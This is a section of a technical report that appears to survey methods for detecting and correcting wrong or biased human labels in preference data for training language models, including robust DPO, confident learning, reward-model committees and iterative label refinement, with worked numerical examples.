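For preference data, the simplest version assumes that every recorded choice has the same probability ε of being reversed. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, apply this idea to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without first training a separate reward model. If L is the ordinary loss on a comparison, their corrected loss is:

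[(1 − ε) × L(recorded choice) − ε × L(opposite choice)] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose the model gives the truly preferred response an 80% chance of winning, and annotators reverse 20% of choices. The ordinary loss is 0.22 when the label is right and 1.61 when it is reversed. The corrected losses are −0.24 and 2.07. Since four in five labels are right, the corrected losses average 0.22, which is the loss the model would have had with perfect labels. The same formula can correct the loss of a reward model.

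The correction needs more data as the noise grows. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove an upper bound on the model's error that is proportional to 1/((1 − 2ε)√n), where n is the number of comparisons and ε is the fraction of choices reversed. With 40% of choices reversed, keeping this bound at its noise-free level takes 25 times as many comparisons.

Researchers tested the method by training a small language model to write positive film reviews. They used a separate model's scores of how positive each review was as the ground truth, and randomly reversed 40% of the 10,000 training comparisons.

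| Training method | Average score after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| DPO on correct comparisons | 0.99 |
| DPO on noisy comparisons | 0.88 |
| Conservative DPO on noisy comparisons | 0.83 |
| Robust DPO on noisy comparisons | 0.99 |

Conservative DPO, a common remedy, adds the loss on the opposite choice instead of subtracting it. This makes the model less confident but doesn't remove the distortion.

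The researchers reversed choices at random and at one fixed rate, which is the kind of error the method assumes. They also tried the method on HH-RLHF, where nobody knows how many labels are wrong. Of the four values of ε they tested, 0.1 predicted held-out choices best. With Llama-2-7B, an AI judge's preference for the trained model's responses over the dataset's chosen ones improved by 51.2% with robust DPO and 45.8% with ordinary DPO. This supports the method, but the held-out choices may contain the same shared biases as the training data, so they cannot show whether the correction removed those biases.

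### Why a fixed flip rate leaves shared bias in place

A fixed flip rate pulls every preference towards 50% by the same proportion, and the correction pushes it back. This works for misclicks and lapses of attention. But suppose annotators choose the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time. If the true preference is 50%, random reversals leave it at 50%, so no fixed rate can explain the extra votes for length. The corrected model interprets them as a real preference that random errors have weakened:

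true preference for the longer response = (0.6 − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

| Assumed flip rate | Inferred preference for the longer response | Bonus for length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 10% | 62.5% | 0.51 |
| 20% | 66.7% | 0.69 |
| 30% | 75% | 1.10 |

The correction estimates what annotators would have chosen without random slips, so it restores their shared bias to full strength. If the assumed slip rate is too high, the correction exaggerates the bias. It never changes which response the majority preferred, because a slip rate below 50% cannot turn a minority into a majority.

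An accurate model of the bias would have a high flip rate when the worse response is longer and a low flip rate when the better response is longer. A single rate for the whole dataset averages these together, as does a larger transition matrix if its error rates depend only on the true class.

### Letting reliability vary

One family of models gives each item its own difficulty. A well-known example is GLAD, from 2009, in which the chance that an annotator is right is:

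P(right) = σ(annotator's ability × ease of the item)

In GLAD, an annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an ease of 1, and 55% of the time when the ease is 0.1. The model therefore gives less weight to votes on hard items. But ease is always positive, so a competent annotator's modeled accuracy never falls below chance, even on the hardest item. GLAD therefore cannot represent an item that misleads competent annotators into choosing the wrong answer, such as the clip of the robot hand.

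*Exploiting Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks with Latent Worker/Task Correlation Information* (2020) describes a more flexible model that divides each true class into subtypes and lets annotators' errors vary together within a subtype. In principle, one subtype could contain the pairs in which the better response is shorter. But if every annotator is wrong on those pairs, the votes look the same as if the longer response were better, so the model needs other evidence to identify the subtype.

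Reliability can also depend on what the annotator knows. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for how well an annotator's choice is likely to reflect their true preferences. The researchers tested it where annotators were likely to give unreliable feedback, and the resulting preference models valued factual accuracy more than those from existing methods. A simple version of such an adjustment would be:

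P(A chosen) = σ(k × (r(A) − r(B)))

Here k is high when the annotator can judge the question well and close to zero when they cannot. Suppose a correct answer should get a reward 2.2 higher than a false one. Annotators who can check the facts would choose the correct answer 90% of the time. Annotators with a k of 0.2 would choose it only 61% of the time, and a standard reward model trained on their choices would learn a gap of about 0.44. A model that is given k can recover the gap of 2.2.

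Developers can infer only the product of k and the reward gap from the choices alone, so they need separate evidence about k, such as a test of the annotators' knowledge. Because k only strengthens or weakens a preference, adjusting it cannot correct labels from annotators who consistently favour the false answer.

A model can represent such a bias by adding a term for it:

P(A chosen) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + b × (length of A − length of B))

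Developers could then drop the length term after training and keep r. This is similar to the length adjustment that Movva and colleagues used to study preference datasets. But ordinary choices show only the total effect of length, so developers can't tell from them whether annotators value the extra detail or mistake length for quality. Developers have to decide what share of the effect counts as error, or measure that share using pairs whose quality they already know.

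### Treating annotation as measurement

Psychometrics, the statistical study of tests and questionnaires, offers another way to separate the annotator from the thing they judge. Exam boards have long had to deal with markers who are unusually harsh or who avoid the ends of the scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply this approach to ratings of AI output. Their model describes the odds that a response gets a score of k instead of k − 1:

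ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = quality − difficulty of the criterion − annotator's severity − threshold for k

The thresholds vary by annotator, so the model can also detect annotators who mostly use the middle of the scale. An annotator whose severity is 1 point higher than another's has 63% lower odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores to the same response.

One analysis adjusted ratings from Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 work on summarising text to account for differences in how annotators rated. Fifteen annotators had scored summaries from 19 sources, including people and language models, for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. Three annotators were consistently lenient and three were relatively severe, one of whom also tended to avoid extreme scores. Before the adjustment, T5 had the highest average rating among the language models. Afterwards, two models trained with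 human feedback moved above both T5 and the human-written summaries.

This shows that the choice of annotators can affect which system appears best, but the new ranking is uncertain. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model separately for each source because they could not estimate a version covering all of them, and separate fits may not put every source on quite the same scale. They also had no ground truth to check the new ranking against, and they call the study a proof of concept.

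Correcting for severity also matters less for preference data. An annotator who marks everything one point too low will still choose the same response from a pair. Because the model measures severity relative to other annotators, any extra points that all of them gave for fluent but false statements would raise its estimate of the summary's quality.

### Did filtering remove error or disagreement?

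*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether annotators' responses measure stable preferences. If a person has no such preference, a model of annotators' accuracy cannot recover one. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems harm ratings of 100 and 0, although the requests differed mainly in wording.

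Ghafouri and colleagues then tested what happens when developers remove inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful it would be to answer a prompt. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator:

inconsistency = variance of ratings within a theme / variance expected in random groups of the same person's ratings

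Keeping only annotators below the median ratio changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. In an appendix simulation with five annotators per prompt, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent annotators voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent ones did. It is unclear how these counts relate to the 18.6%. The more consistent annotators also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale.

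The study does not show whether the filter removed error or disagreement, because the prompts have no agreed correct ratings. Some of the removed ratings were probably unreliable. On pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. But the filter used the spread of ratings within a theme, and prompts on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are. Someone who rates a question about preventing self-harm at 10 and a request for self-harm instructions at 95 will look less consistent than someone who rates both above 90. The first person may be drawing a finer distinction, and will also have a lower average harm rating. The filter could therefore have removed more permissive views along with careless answers.

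A better test would be to ask the same person the same question twice. If the answers differ, disagreement between people cannot be the reason, although the annotator may have changed their mind. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 20 other items in between, and estimate that a 5% repeat rate would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency would produce better reward models.

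Consistency checks cannot detect an annotator who misunderstands the instructions in the same way every time. An annotator who always chooses the longer response would pass, and would gain influence as developers removed less consistent annotators.

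## How does data cleaning find bad labels, and when does it remove the good ones?

Annotator-error models such as Dawid and Skene's rely on several people labelling the same items, but many datasets record only one label per item. Data cleaning can still look for mistakes in these datasets, usually by training a model on all the labels and flagging a label as suspect if the model assigns a high probability to a different one. This is also a way of inspecting a trained model, but it checks the outputs one example at a time and doesn't look for the general rule behind them.

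### Confident learning step by step

A well-known version is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang set out in *Confident Learning* (2019). It needs only the recorded labels and a classifier that gives each class a probability:

1. Split the data into parts, such as four. Train the classifier on all but one part, then have it predict the labels in the part left out. Repeat until every example has a prediction from a classifier that never saw its label, since a classifier that had seen the label might have memorised it.
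2. Set a threshold for each class. This is the average probability that the classifier gave to the class over all the examples labelled as that class.
3. Compare each example's probabilities with the thresholds. If the probability of a class reaches its threshold, the example probably belongs to that class. If several classes qualify, choose the one with the highest probability.
4. Count the examples for each combination of recorded label and probable class. An example is a suspect if the two differ.
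5. Rank the suspects by how far the probability of the recorded label falls below that of the most likely alternative. Remove them and train the final model on the rest.

Suppose annotators have labelled eight images of handwritten digits as 1 or 7.

| Image | Recorded label | Probability of 1 | Probability of 7 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 95% | 5% | Probably 1 |
| b | 1 | 90% | 10% | Probably 1 |
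| c | 1 | 90% | 10% | Probably 1 |
| d | 1 | 5% | 95% | Suspect, probably 7 |
| e | 7 | 20% | 80% | Probably 7 |
| f | 7 | 30% | 70% | Probably 7 |
| g | 7 | 60% | 40% | Below both thresholds |
| h | 7 | 90% | 10% | Suspect, probably 1 |

The threshold for 1 is the average of 95%, 90%, 90% and 5%, which is 70%. The threshold for 7 is 50%. Images d and h are suspects, and d ranks first because its recorded label is 90 points less likely than the alternative. Image g stays in the dataset because neither of its probabilities reaches the threshold for that class. A simpler rule that flagged every label the classifier disagreed with would have removed g too. If the classifier is overconfident about one class, that class's threshold also rises, which adjusts for the overconfidence.

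Developers can also use the counts to estimate how often annotators confuse each pair of classes. They can then use these estimates as the noise transition matrix from the previous section and correct the training loss instead of removing labels.

### A guarantee and its conditions

Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, confident learning finds every wrong label and flags no correct ones. The main condition, according to the MIT lecture *Advanced Confident Learning* (2024), is that examples of each class get the correct label more often than any other label. The classifier's probabilities can be wrong, as long as the errors are not large enough to move an example across a threshold.

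The proof also assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true class. Northcutt and colleagues tested the method on such errors by changing CIFAR-10 labels at rates that varied by class. With 20% of labels wrong, it found 86% to 88% of the errors, but about 30% of the labels it flagged were correct. Removing the flagged labels still raised the final classifier's accuracy from 78% to 91%, so losing some correct labels evidently did less harm than keeping the wrong ones.

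The method is less precise on real data. People examined 500 of the ImageNet images it flagged and found problems with 58%, including wrong labels, photographs of several objects, and overlapping classes such as "tub" and "bathtub". In Amazon reviews, it tended to flag correct ratings of sarcastic reviews. One customer gave a single star and wrote "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b", but the classifier, which largely ignored word order, predicted a much higher rating. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also reports a mismatch on CIFAR-10 between the errors that confident learning found and those that people recognised.

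Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, repeated an earlier check of labels that confident learning had flagged in film and product reviews. Five people read each review, and the original label counted as correct if at least three agreed with it. In the earlier check, 45% of the flagged film review labels counted as correct, but some checkers had spent unreasonably little time on the text. With stricter quality controls, the figure rose to 59%, so deleting every flagged film review would have removed more good labels than bad ones. For product reviews, the figure rose from 27% to 49%.

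### When the correct labels look wrong

A systematic error can make data cleaning remove good labels and keep bad ones. For example, a dataset might contain 1,000 comparisons between two responses. In 900 ordinary pairs, annotators choose the better response 80% of the time. In the other 100, one response is confident but false and the other is correct but plainer, and annotators choose the false one 80% of the time. A model that learns both patterns will give an 80% probability to whichever response annotators usually favour.

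The two classes are "first response better" and "second response better". If the order of the responses is random, both classes have the same threshold:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The model's 80% is above this threshold, so confident learning flags every label that goes against the annotators' usual choice.

| Pairs | Correct labels before | Wrong labels before | Correct labels after | Wrong labels after |
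|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 720 | 180 | 720 | 0 |
| With a confident false answer | 20 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| All | 740 | 260 | 720 | 80 |

Cleaning raised the share of correct labels from 74% to 90%, and 180 of the 200 labels it removed were wrong. The other 20 were the only labels that could have taught a reward model to prefer the correct answer to the confident false one. Before cleaning, the labels on these pairs implied a reward gap of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, in favour of the false answer. Afterwards, every remaining label on these pairs favours the false answer, so training can keep reducing its loss by widening the gap. Flipping the suspect labels instead of removing them would have made all 100 labels on these pairs wrong.

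A developer who checked the guarantee's condition might not notice the problem, because across the whole dataset annotators label each class correctly 74% of the time, well above the 50% needed with two classes. The condition fails only among the pairs with a confident false answer, and the proof does not cover error rates that differ between kinds of input.

Weaker biases can remain in the data unchanged. If annotators choose the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time, the model's predicted probability of 60% is below the threshold, so the method flags nothing.

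The reversal happens only if the model has learned the annotators' error. If the model predicted the correct answer, cleaning would flag the 80 wrong labels instead.

### Testing with mistakes that people really made

Most studies of data cleaning create errors by changing labels at random. Chong and colleagues instead used mistakes people had made. One of their datasets, TweetNLP, labels each word in a set of tweets with its part of speech. Experts supplied one set of labels, and crowdworkers separately supplied another. *Working with Label Errors in NLP* (2022), a summary of the work, gives an example in which two crowdworkers confused the noun "advice" with the verb "advise".

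Chong and colleagues treated the experts' labels as correct and replaced some with crowdworkers' labels. In one version, they randomly swapped in labels from individual crowdworkers who disagreed with the experts, until 5% of the labels were wrong. In another, they used the crowd's majority vote wherever it differed from the experts' label, which made 20.5% of the labels wrong. The second version is close to what this report calls shared bias.

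Random errors hardly affected the models' true accuracy, as Rolnick and colleagues had found, but the crowd's errors lowered it roughly in proportion to their number. According to the summary, models learned to reproduce patterns of human error even when only 5% to 15% of the labels were wrong.

Chong and colleagues looked for the errors with a simpler method than confident learning. They fine-tuned a pretrained language model on the flawed labels and ranked other examples by their loss, so that the labels to which the model gave the lowest probability came first. Their best version averaged the predictions of three models. They compared it with confident learning applied to a much weaker classifier. Each method flagged as many labels as there were errors, so the figures in the table are both the share of flagged labels that were wrong and the share of errors found.

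| Source of the errors | Flagging at random | Confident learning, weaker classifier | Three language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual crowdworkers | 5% | 36% | 66% |
| Majority of crowdworkers | 20% | 44% | 48% |

The better models were much better at finding individual crowdworkers' mistakes but only slightly better at finding mistakes made by the majority. More than half of the labels they flagged in the second dataset were correct. The majority's mistakes were harder to separate from correct labels because many had an equally low loss. Adding confident learning to the language models made almost no difference.

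### Test sets that share the error

Developers normally check the effect of cleaning on a test set, but the test labels may contain the same errors as the training labels. Chong and colleagues compared the accuracy measured on flawed test labels with the true accuracy on the experts' labels. They then corrected the most suspicious labels in the test set and in the validation set used to choose between models, left the training labels unchanged, and measured again.

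| Source of the errors | Measured accuracy | True accuracy | Measured after correction | True after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual crowdworkers | 89.3% | 92.8% | 92.9% | 93.0% |
| Majority of crowdworkers | 89.3% | 82.0% | 88.5% | 82.0% |

Individual crowdworkers' errors in the test labels made the model look worse than it was, because some of its right answers were counted as wrong. Correcting the suspicious labels almost eliminated the difference between its measured and true scores. The majority's errors made the model look 7.3 points better than it was, because it had learned the same mistakes. Correction reduced that difference only to 6.5 points, probably because wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes have a low loss and so rank among the least suspicious.

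The two models had the same measured accuracy, although one was nearly 11 points less accurate by the experts' labels. A developer without those labels would have had no reason to prefer the better model.

### An audit of safety datasets

*Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) looked for wrong labels in 11 datasets used to train models to recognise or avoid harmful text. Its method compares each text's label with the labels of its neighbours, the texts with the most similar embeddings. If a text labelled "safe" has mostly "unsafe" neighbours, its label is suspect. The method estimates how many labels to flag from patterns of agreement between neighbours.

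The algorithm flagged and changed an average of 6.16% of the labels, ranging from 2.2% in the cleanest dataset to 15.1% in the noisiest. People did not check all of the flagged labels, so these percentages are not measured error rates.

The two highest figures are also high in large part because of how Zhu and colleagues prepared the data. The highest comes from the part of HH-RLHF in which annotators chose the less harmful of two conversations. Zhu and colleagues split each pair and labelled the chosen conversation harmless and the other harmful. Both might have been harmful, so a label could be wrong even when the annotator's choice was correct. The second highest, 12.4%, comes from conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. Zhu and colleagues gave each exchange the label of the whole conversation, so a harmless exchange could be labelled harmful. The average for the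 other nine datasets is 4.5%.

The audit's evidence that cleaning improved the models is also limited. On one safety dataset, BeaverTails, Zhu and colleagues found that the model trained and tested on the original labels was 88.4% accurate, while the model trained and tested on the cleaned labels was 92.1% accurate. When they tested both models only on examples where the original and cleaned labels agreed, the gap was smaller, at 91.6% versus 92.1%. This test is fairer, but it leaves out every label that the cleaning changed, so it cannot show whether the changes were right.

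The method has the same weakness as confident learning when annotators share a bias. If most of them mistake a certain kind of harmful answer for a safe one, the neighbours of such an answer will usually be labelled "safe", and the few correct labels will look like mistakes.

### Asking a committee of reward models

One way to avoid learning a dataset's errors is to judge its labels with models trained on other data. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) had a committee of eight leading reward models score both responses in every HH-RLHF pair, then counted how many models agreed with the annotator's choice.

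| Models that agreed with the annotator | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|
| None | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 37.1% |

Most of the models therefore disagreed with the annotator on about a quarter of the pairs. To find out why, Yeh and colleagues sampled 40 pairs from each group and asked three new annotators to judge them and explain their reasoning. Unlike the original annotators, these people could answer that both responses were good or both were bad. The study identified six sources of unreliability:

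- The original annotator made a clear mistake. When a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, for example, the chosen response suggested asking the dog.
- The question was subjective, such as a request for travel recommendations.
- Annotators cared about different things, such as a direct answer or a helpful follow-up question.
- Annotators agreed about a flaw but not about how serious it was.
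- Both responses gave harmful advice.
- Both responses were false or irrelevant.

Reversing the label is clearly right only for the first source. Yeh and colleagues looked at pairs where all eight models and most of the new annotators disagreed with the original label. Clear mistakes accounted for 64% of these cases. In another 18%, both responses were harmful, false or irrelevant, so reversing the label would still have trained the model to prefer a bad response.

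Yeh and colleagues used these results to design source-aware cleaning, which flips the label when no model agrees with the annotator. In the harmlessness part of the dataset, it removes pairs where only one to three models agree with the annotator, because both responses are often bad. It keeps everything else, including most disagreements that might reflect differences in taste.

They trained one language model on the cleaned data and another on the original data, then had GPT-4o compare their responses to 100 prompts. The model trained on cleaned data won or tied 77% of the time. This was better than the alternatives they tried, including one that looked for suspect labels using models trained on HH-RLHF itself. They also report that accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%, but they tested each model on its own version of the dataset. Some of the gain may have come from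 cleaning the test labels, which could have made them easier to predict.

If the eight models made independent errors on 20% of pairs, all eight would be wrong on only about three pairs in a million. Their unanimous disagreement with a label would then be almost conclusive evidence that the label was wrong. But reward models can share errors, such as the preference for jargon that Bharadwaj and colleagues found. If all eight models favour jargon, source-aware cleaning will reverse the label of an annotator who correctly preferred the plain answer.

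The new annotators tended to agree with the committee when it disagreed with the original label, which is somewhat reassuring. But they judged only 40 such pairs, and people can share a bias with reward models trained on human choices. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that the committee's preferences may differ from people's true preferences. They suggest having annotators recheck any label that all the models disagree with, which would be safer than flipping it automatically.

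### Thirteen cleaning methods compared

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) tested 13 data-cleaning methods on four preference datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. Two methods use a language model as a judge, and six use reward models, trained on the dataset itself or taken from elsewhere. The other five use general signs of quality, such as how complex the prompt is or how much it helps predict the response. Several methods come in two versions, one that removes suspect pairs and one that flips their labels.

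In the main experiment, Yeh and Li used DPO to train the same language model on each cleaned dataset. A reward model not used in the cleaning then scored the trained models' responses. The table shows the average scores for some of the methods.

| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove if most of a committee disagrees | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
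| Flip if most of a committee disagrees | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove if the whole committee disagrees | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Flip if the whole committee disagrees | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Remove if reward models trained on the dataset give a low margin | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Remove if a language model judge disagrees | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Keep only the most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

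Only one of the 13 cleaning methods raised the score on all four datasets. It removed a pair when most of a six-model committee disagreed with the label. Three other methods lowered the score on all four, and on UltraFeedback only three of the 13 scored higher than no cleaning.

Yeh and Li tested the majority method with DPO and seven alternatives on four datasets, and it raised the average score in 30 of the 32 combinations. With robust DPO, the score rose on all four datasets, so cleaning can add to the loss correction described in the previous section. The gains were less consistent across language models. When they repeated the DPO experiment with four other models, the score rose in 11 of 16 cases.

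Removing suspect pairs usually worked better than flipping their labels. Five methods had a removal version and a flipping version, and removal scored higher in 16 of 20 comparisons. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority method had flagged and found many poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without product information. Flipping the label cannot fix a poor prompt, and some of the flagged labels were already correct. Flipping is easier to justify when a person has decided which preference to reverse, as when Movva and colleagues relabelled votes against refusals.

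The results also cast doubt on the flipping rule in source-aware cleaning. Flipping labels that the whole committee disagreed with helped on HH-RLHF, the dataset for which Yeh and colleagues designed the rule, but lowered the score on the other three datasets. However, the rule is only one part of their method, and the benchmark used a different committee.

The results on PKU-SafeRLHF are harder to explain. Removing pairs whose labels the whole committee opposed roughly halved the score, while removing those that a majority opposed gave the best score. The majority method removes all the pairs that the unanimous method does, plus others. If the unanimously opposed labels were mostly wrong, removing them should not have done so much damage. The scores must therefore depend on more than the number of wrong labels removed.

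One cleaning method keeps the 6,000 most complex prompts and ignores the labels. Yet when GPT-4o compared responses from models trained on cleaned and original data, this method had the highest rate of wins and ties on both HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. Some of the benefit of cleaning therefore probably comes from choosing better prompts rather than from removing annotators' mistakes.

Yeh and Li had no ground truth for the labels, so they could not measure how many correct ones each method removed. They judged cleaning by its effect on the final model, which they measured mainly with other models. If a committee of reward models removes labels that conflict with its scores, another reward model with similar biases may score the final model higher even if the removed labels were correct. Yeh and Li found significant agreement between GPT-4o and people on 50 examples from HH-RLHF. This supports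 using GPT-4o in place of those people, but cannot rule out a bias that both share.

### Using comparisons to replace bad answers

Developers often train a language model to imitate written answers before they train it on comparisons, so it can learn errors from those answers too. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, use annotators' comparisons to improve the answers instead of training the model on the comparisons directly. Their method, iterative label refinement, repeats these steps:

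1. Split the prompts and their answers into two halves and train a model on each.
2. Have each model write new answers for the half it was not trained on. As in confident learning, this stops a model from repeating answers it has memorised.
3. Ask an annotator to compare each new answer with the existing one.
4. Replace existing answers when the annotator prefers the new one, changing at most 15% of the dataset in each round. If there are more candidates, choose the ones the annotator is most confident about.
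5. Train a new model from scratch on the revised dataset.

This can work because a model trained on flawed answers often makes fewer mistakes than the answers contain, as the weak-to-strong experiments found. Some random errors in the data do not carry over to the new answers. The annotator's comparisons are still necessary, since performance fell when Ye and colleagues replaced answers without them.

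The researchers compared iterative label refinement with several rounds of DPO on mathematics problems, database queries and general instructions. To imitate unreliable annotators, they had a small language model write the original answers and make the comparisons, then trained a larger model on them. Iterative label refinement improved the larger model in all four set-ups, while DPO gave little or no improvement and sometimes made it worse.

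Ye and colleagues trace DPO's failure to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a weak penalty, the model exploits mistakes in the comparisons, while a strong one prevents this but stops the model from unlearning errors it picked up from the original answers. Iterative label refinement avoids the problem by restarting training from scratch in each round. DPO worked well when the answers and comparisons were reliable, and refinement was unnecessary.

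Another test of the method used people, who had one to two minutes to write each answer and up to a minute for each comparison. When one person explained a "random forest", a machine learning method, as an unmapped forest in nature, an annotator replaced this with a model's correct explanation. Refinement again outperformed DPO over two rounds. But the results most resembled those from simulations with poor answers and reliable comparisons, so the annotators probably found the comparisons fairly easy. The test therefore provides little evidence about cases where most annotators prefer the wrong answer.

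The dataset improves only if annotators choose the better answer more than half the time. Suppose half of the existing answers and half of the new answers to a set of questions are correct, and the rest are confident but false. If the correctness of the new answers is independent of that of the existing ones, a quarter of the comparisons could replace a correct answer with a false one, and another quarter could do the reverse. Annotators who prefer the confident false answer 80% of the time would make 80% of the harmful replacements and 20% of the helpful ones. Without the 15% limit, the share of correct answers would fall from 50% to 35% in one round. The limit would slow the decline, but the next model would still learn from a dataset with more false answers than before.

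## Which errors can neither approach find?

Inspecting a model and repairing its labels both need evidence that separates a mistake from a real preference. The data may contain too little of that evidence or none, and people may misread what they find. Collecting more comparisons solves only some of these problems.

### One win rate, several explanations

Suppose annotators choose the longer of two responses 60% of the time. They might truly prefer the longer response 60% of the time and make no mistakes, or prefer it 75% of the time and reverse 30% of their choices. They might even prefer it only 25% of the time and reverse 70% of their choices. A million comparisons would measure that 60% rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, but they couldn't show which of the three explanations is right.

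Asking the same people the same questions again can show how noisy their choices are, but not whether those choices are mostly right. If each annotator has a settled preference about each pair, one who never slips will repeat every choice, while one who independently slips 30% of the time will repeat 58% of them. But an annotator who independently slips 70% of the time will also repeat 58%, so the repeat rate can't distinguish between the two.

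Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this result. They describe a person by a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. They assume that an observer sees only the actions but already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data cannot help. Any reward function is still possible, because some planner would turn it into the same actions.

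The table applies their argument to an annotator who usually picks accurate answers but falls for confident false ones.

| What the annotator wants | How the annotator chooses |
|---|---|
| Accurate answers | Tries to pick them, but confident false answers are misleading |
| Nothing in particular | Makes these choices regardless of any wants |
| Exactly the answers chosen | Always succeeds |
| Anything but the answers chosen | Always fails |
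| Inaccurate answers | Tries to avoid getting them, but confident false answers are misleading |

All five explanations predict the same choice on every pair. Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation in such cases, so Armstrong and Mindermann measured each explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation has to contain enough information to generate the choices. The three in the middle of the table contain little else, so they are about as short as an explanation can be. The last one is the first with two minus signs added, so it is hardly any longer than the first.

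Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most people would accept is much longer than the shortest ones, because it would have to specify every bias exactly. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if the conjecture is wrong, the reversed explanation is still about as simple as the sensible one, and an AI that adopted it would pursue the opposite of what the annotator wants.

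One objection is that the same argument would count against relying on simplicity in physics, where simplicity seems to work well. Physicists could also divide the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions in absurd ways. A possible answer is that physicists mainly need correct predictions. All five explanations in the table give those, but a system acting on the annotator's behalf also has to identify the true one.

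The problem goes away if developers assume enough about how people choose. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates an earlier result about annotators who see everything relevant and follow the Bradley–Terry formula. With unlimited comparisons, their choices determine the value of every outcome up to a constant, which doesn't affect which behaviour is best. But this assumption allows only random mistakes, so a consistent bias towards longer answers counts as a real preference.

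Weaker assumptions can allow for systematic error. Some researchers specify a bias in advance, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and estimate it together with the person's preferences. Others start by assuming people are roughly rational and adjust their model of human planning to fit the data. Armstrong and Mindermann called an early attempt of this kind promising. A third option is to learn how people choose in cases where their goals are already known. Expert-checked labels make this possible for annotators, but the results apply to questions the experts cannot check only if annotators make the same kinds of mistakes on them.

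Looking inside the person would also help, as Armstrong and Mindermann show with the example of Alice, a poker player who calls a bet while holding a strong hand. She may want money and have calculated that her hand is probably better than her opponent Bob's. Or she may want Bob to win and have concluded from his confident play that his hand is better. If Alice were a computer program, we could read its code to find out which. A reward model trained on Alice's choices is much less informative, because it can predict what she does without representing why.

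### Biases too rare to measure

Some biases do leave evidence in the data, but too little to detect. Suppose a feature should make no difference to annotators, but they choose the response that has it 53% of the time. The number of pairs needed to detect this shift from 50% is roughly:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5 / 0.03)² ≈ 2,200

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift, and 0.5 is the standard deviation of a single choice. A pair counts towards the total only if its responses differ in the feature. If one pair in a hundred differs in this way, developers need about 220,000 comparisons.

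They also need more data if they test many features, because some will pass by chance. Keeping the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% across 32 features requires raising the threshold for each feature from 1.96 to 3.16 standard errors, which roughly doubles the amount of data needed.

| Annotators choose the response with the feature | Pairs that differ in the feature | Comparisons if 1% of pairs differ | Comparisons if testing 32 features |
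|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| 53% | 2,200 | 220,000 | 450,000 |
| 51% | 20,000 | 2 million | 4 million |

HH-RLHF has 160,800 pairs, which is too few for the middle row even if developers test only one feature. The table's figures are also optimistic, because they are calculated as if every choice were independent and the responses were otherwise equally good.

A shift this small can still matter. It corresponds to a reward bonus of 0.12, which would raise the share of responses with the feature from 50% to 77% in the idealised version of RLHF with β set to 10. A reward model can also learn a bonus by accident. In a dataset of 77,000 comparisons, about 770 would pair responses that differ in a feature this rare. Even if annotators were indifferent to the feature, the share of those comparisons in which they chose the response with it would be at least 3 percentage points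 away from 50% in about one such dataset in ten.

More data solves this problem, and much less is needed if the pairs are written to differ only in the suspected feature. About 2,200 such pairs are as informative as 220,000 ordinary comparisons. But someone has to suspect the feature first, and tools that suggest features tend to suggest common ones. The average WIMHF feature, for instance, is active in about one pair in eight.

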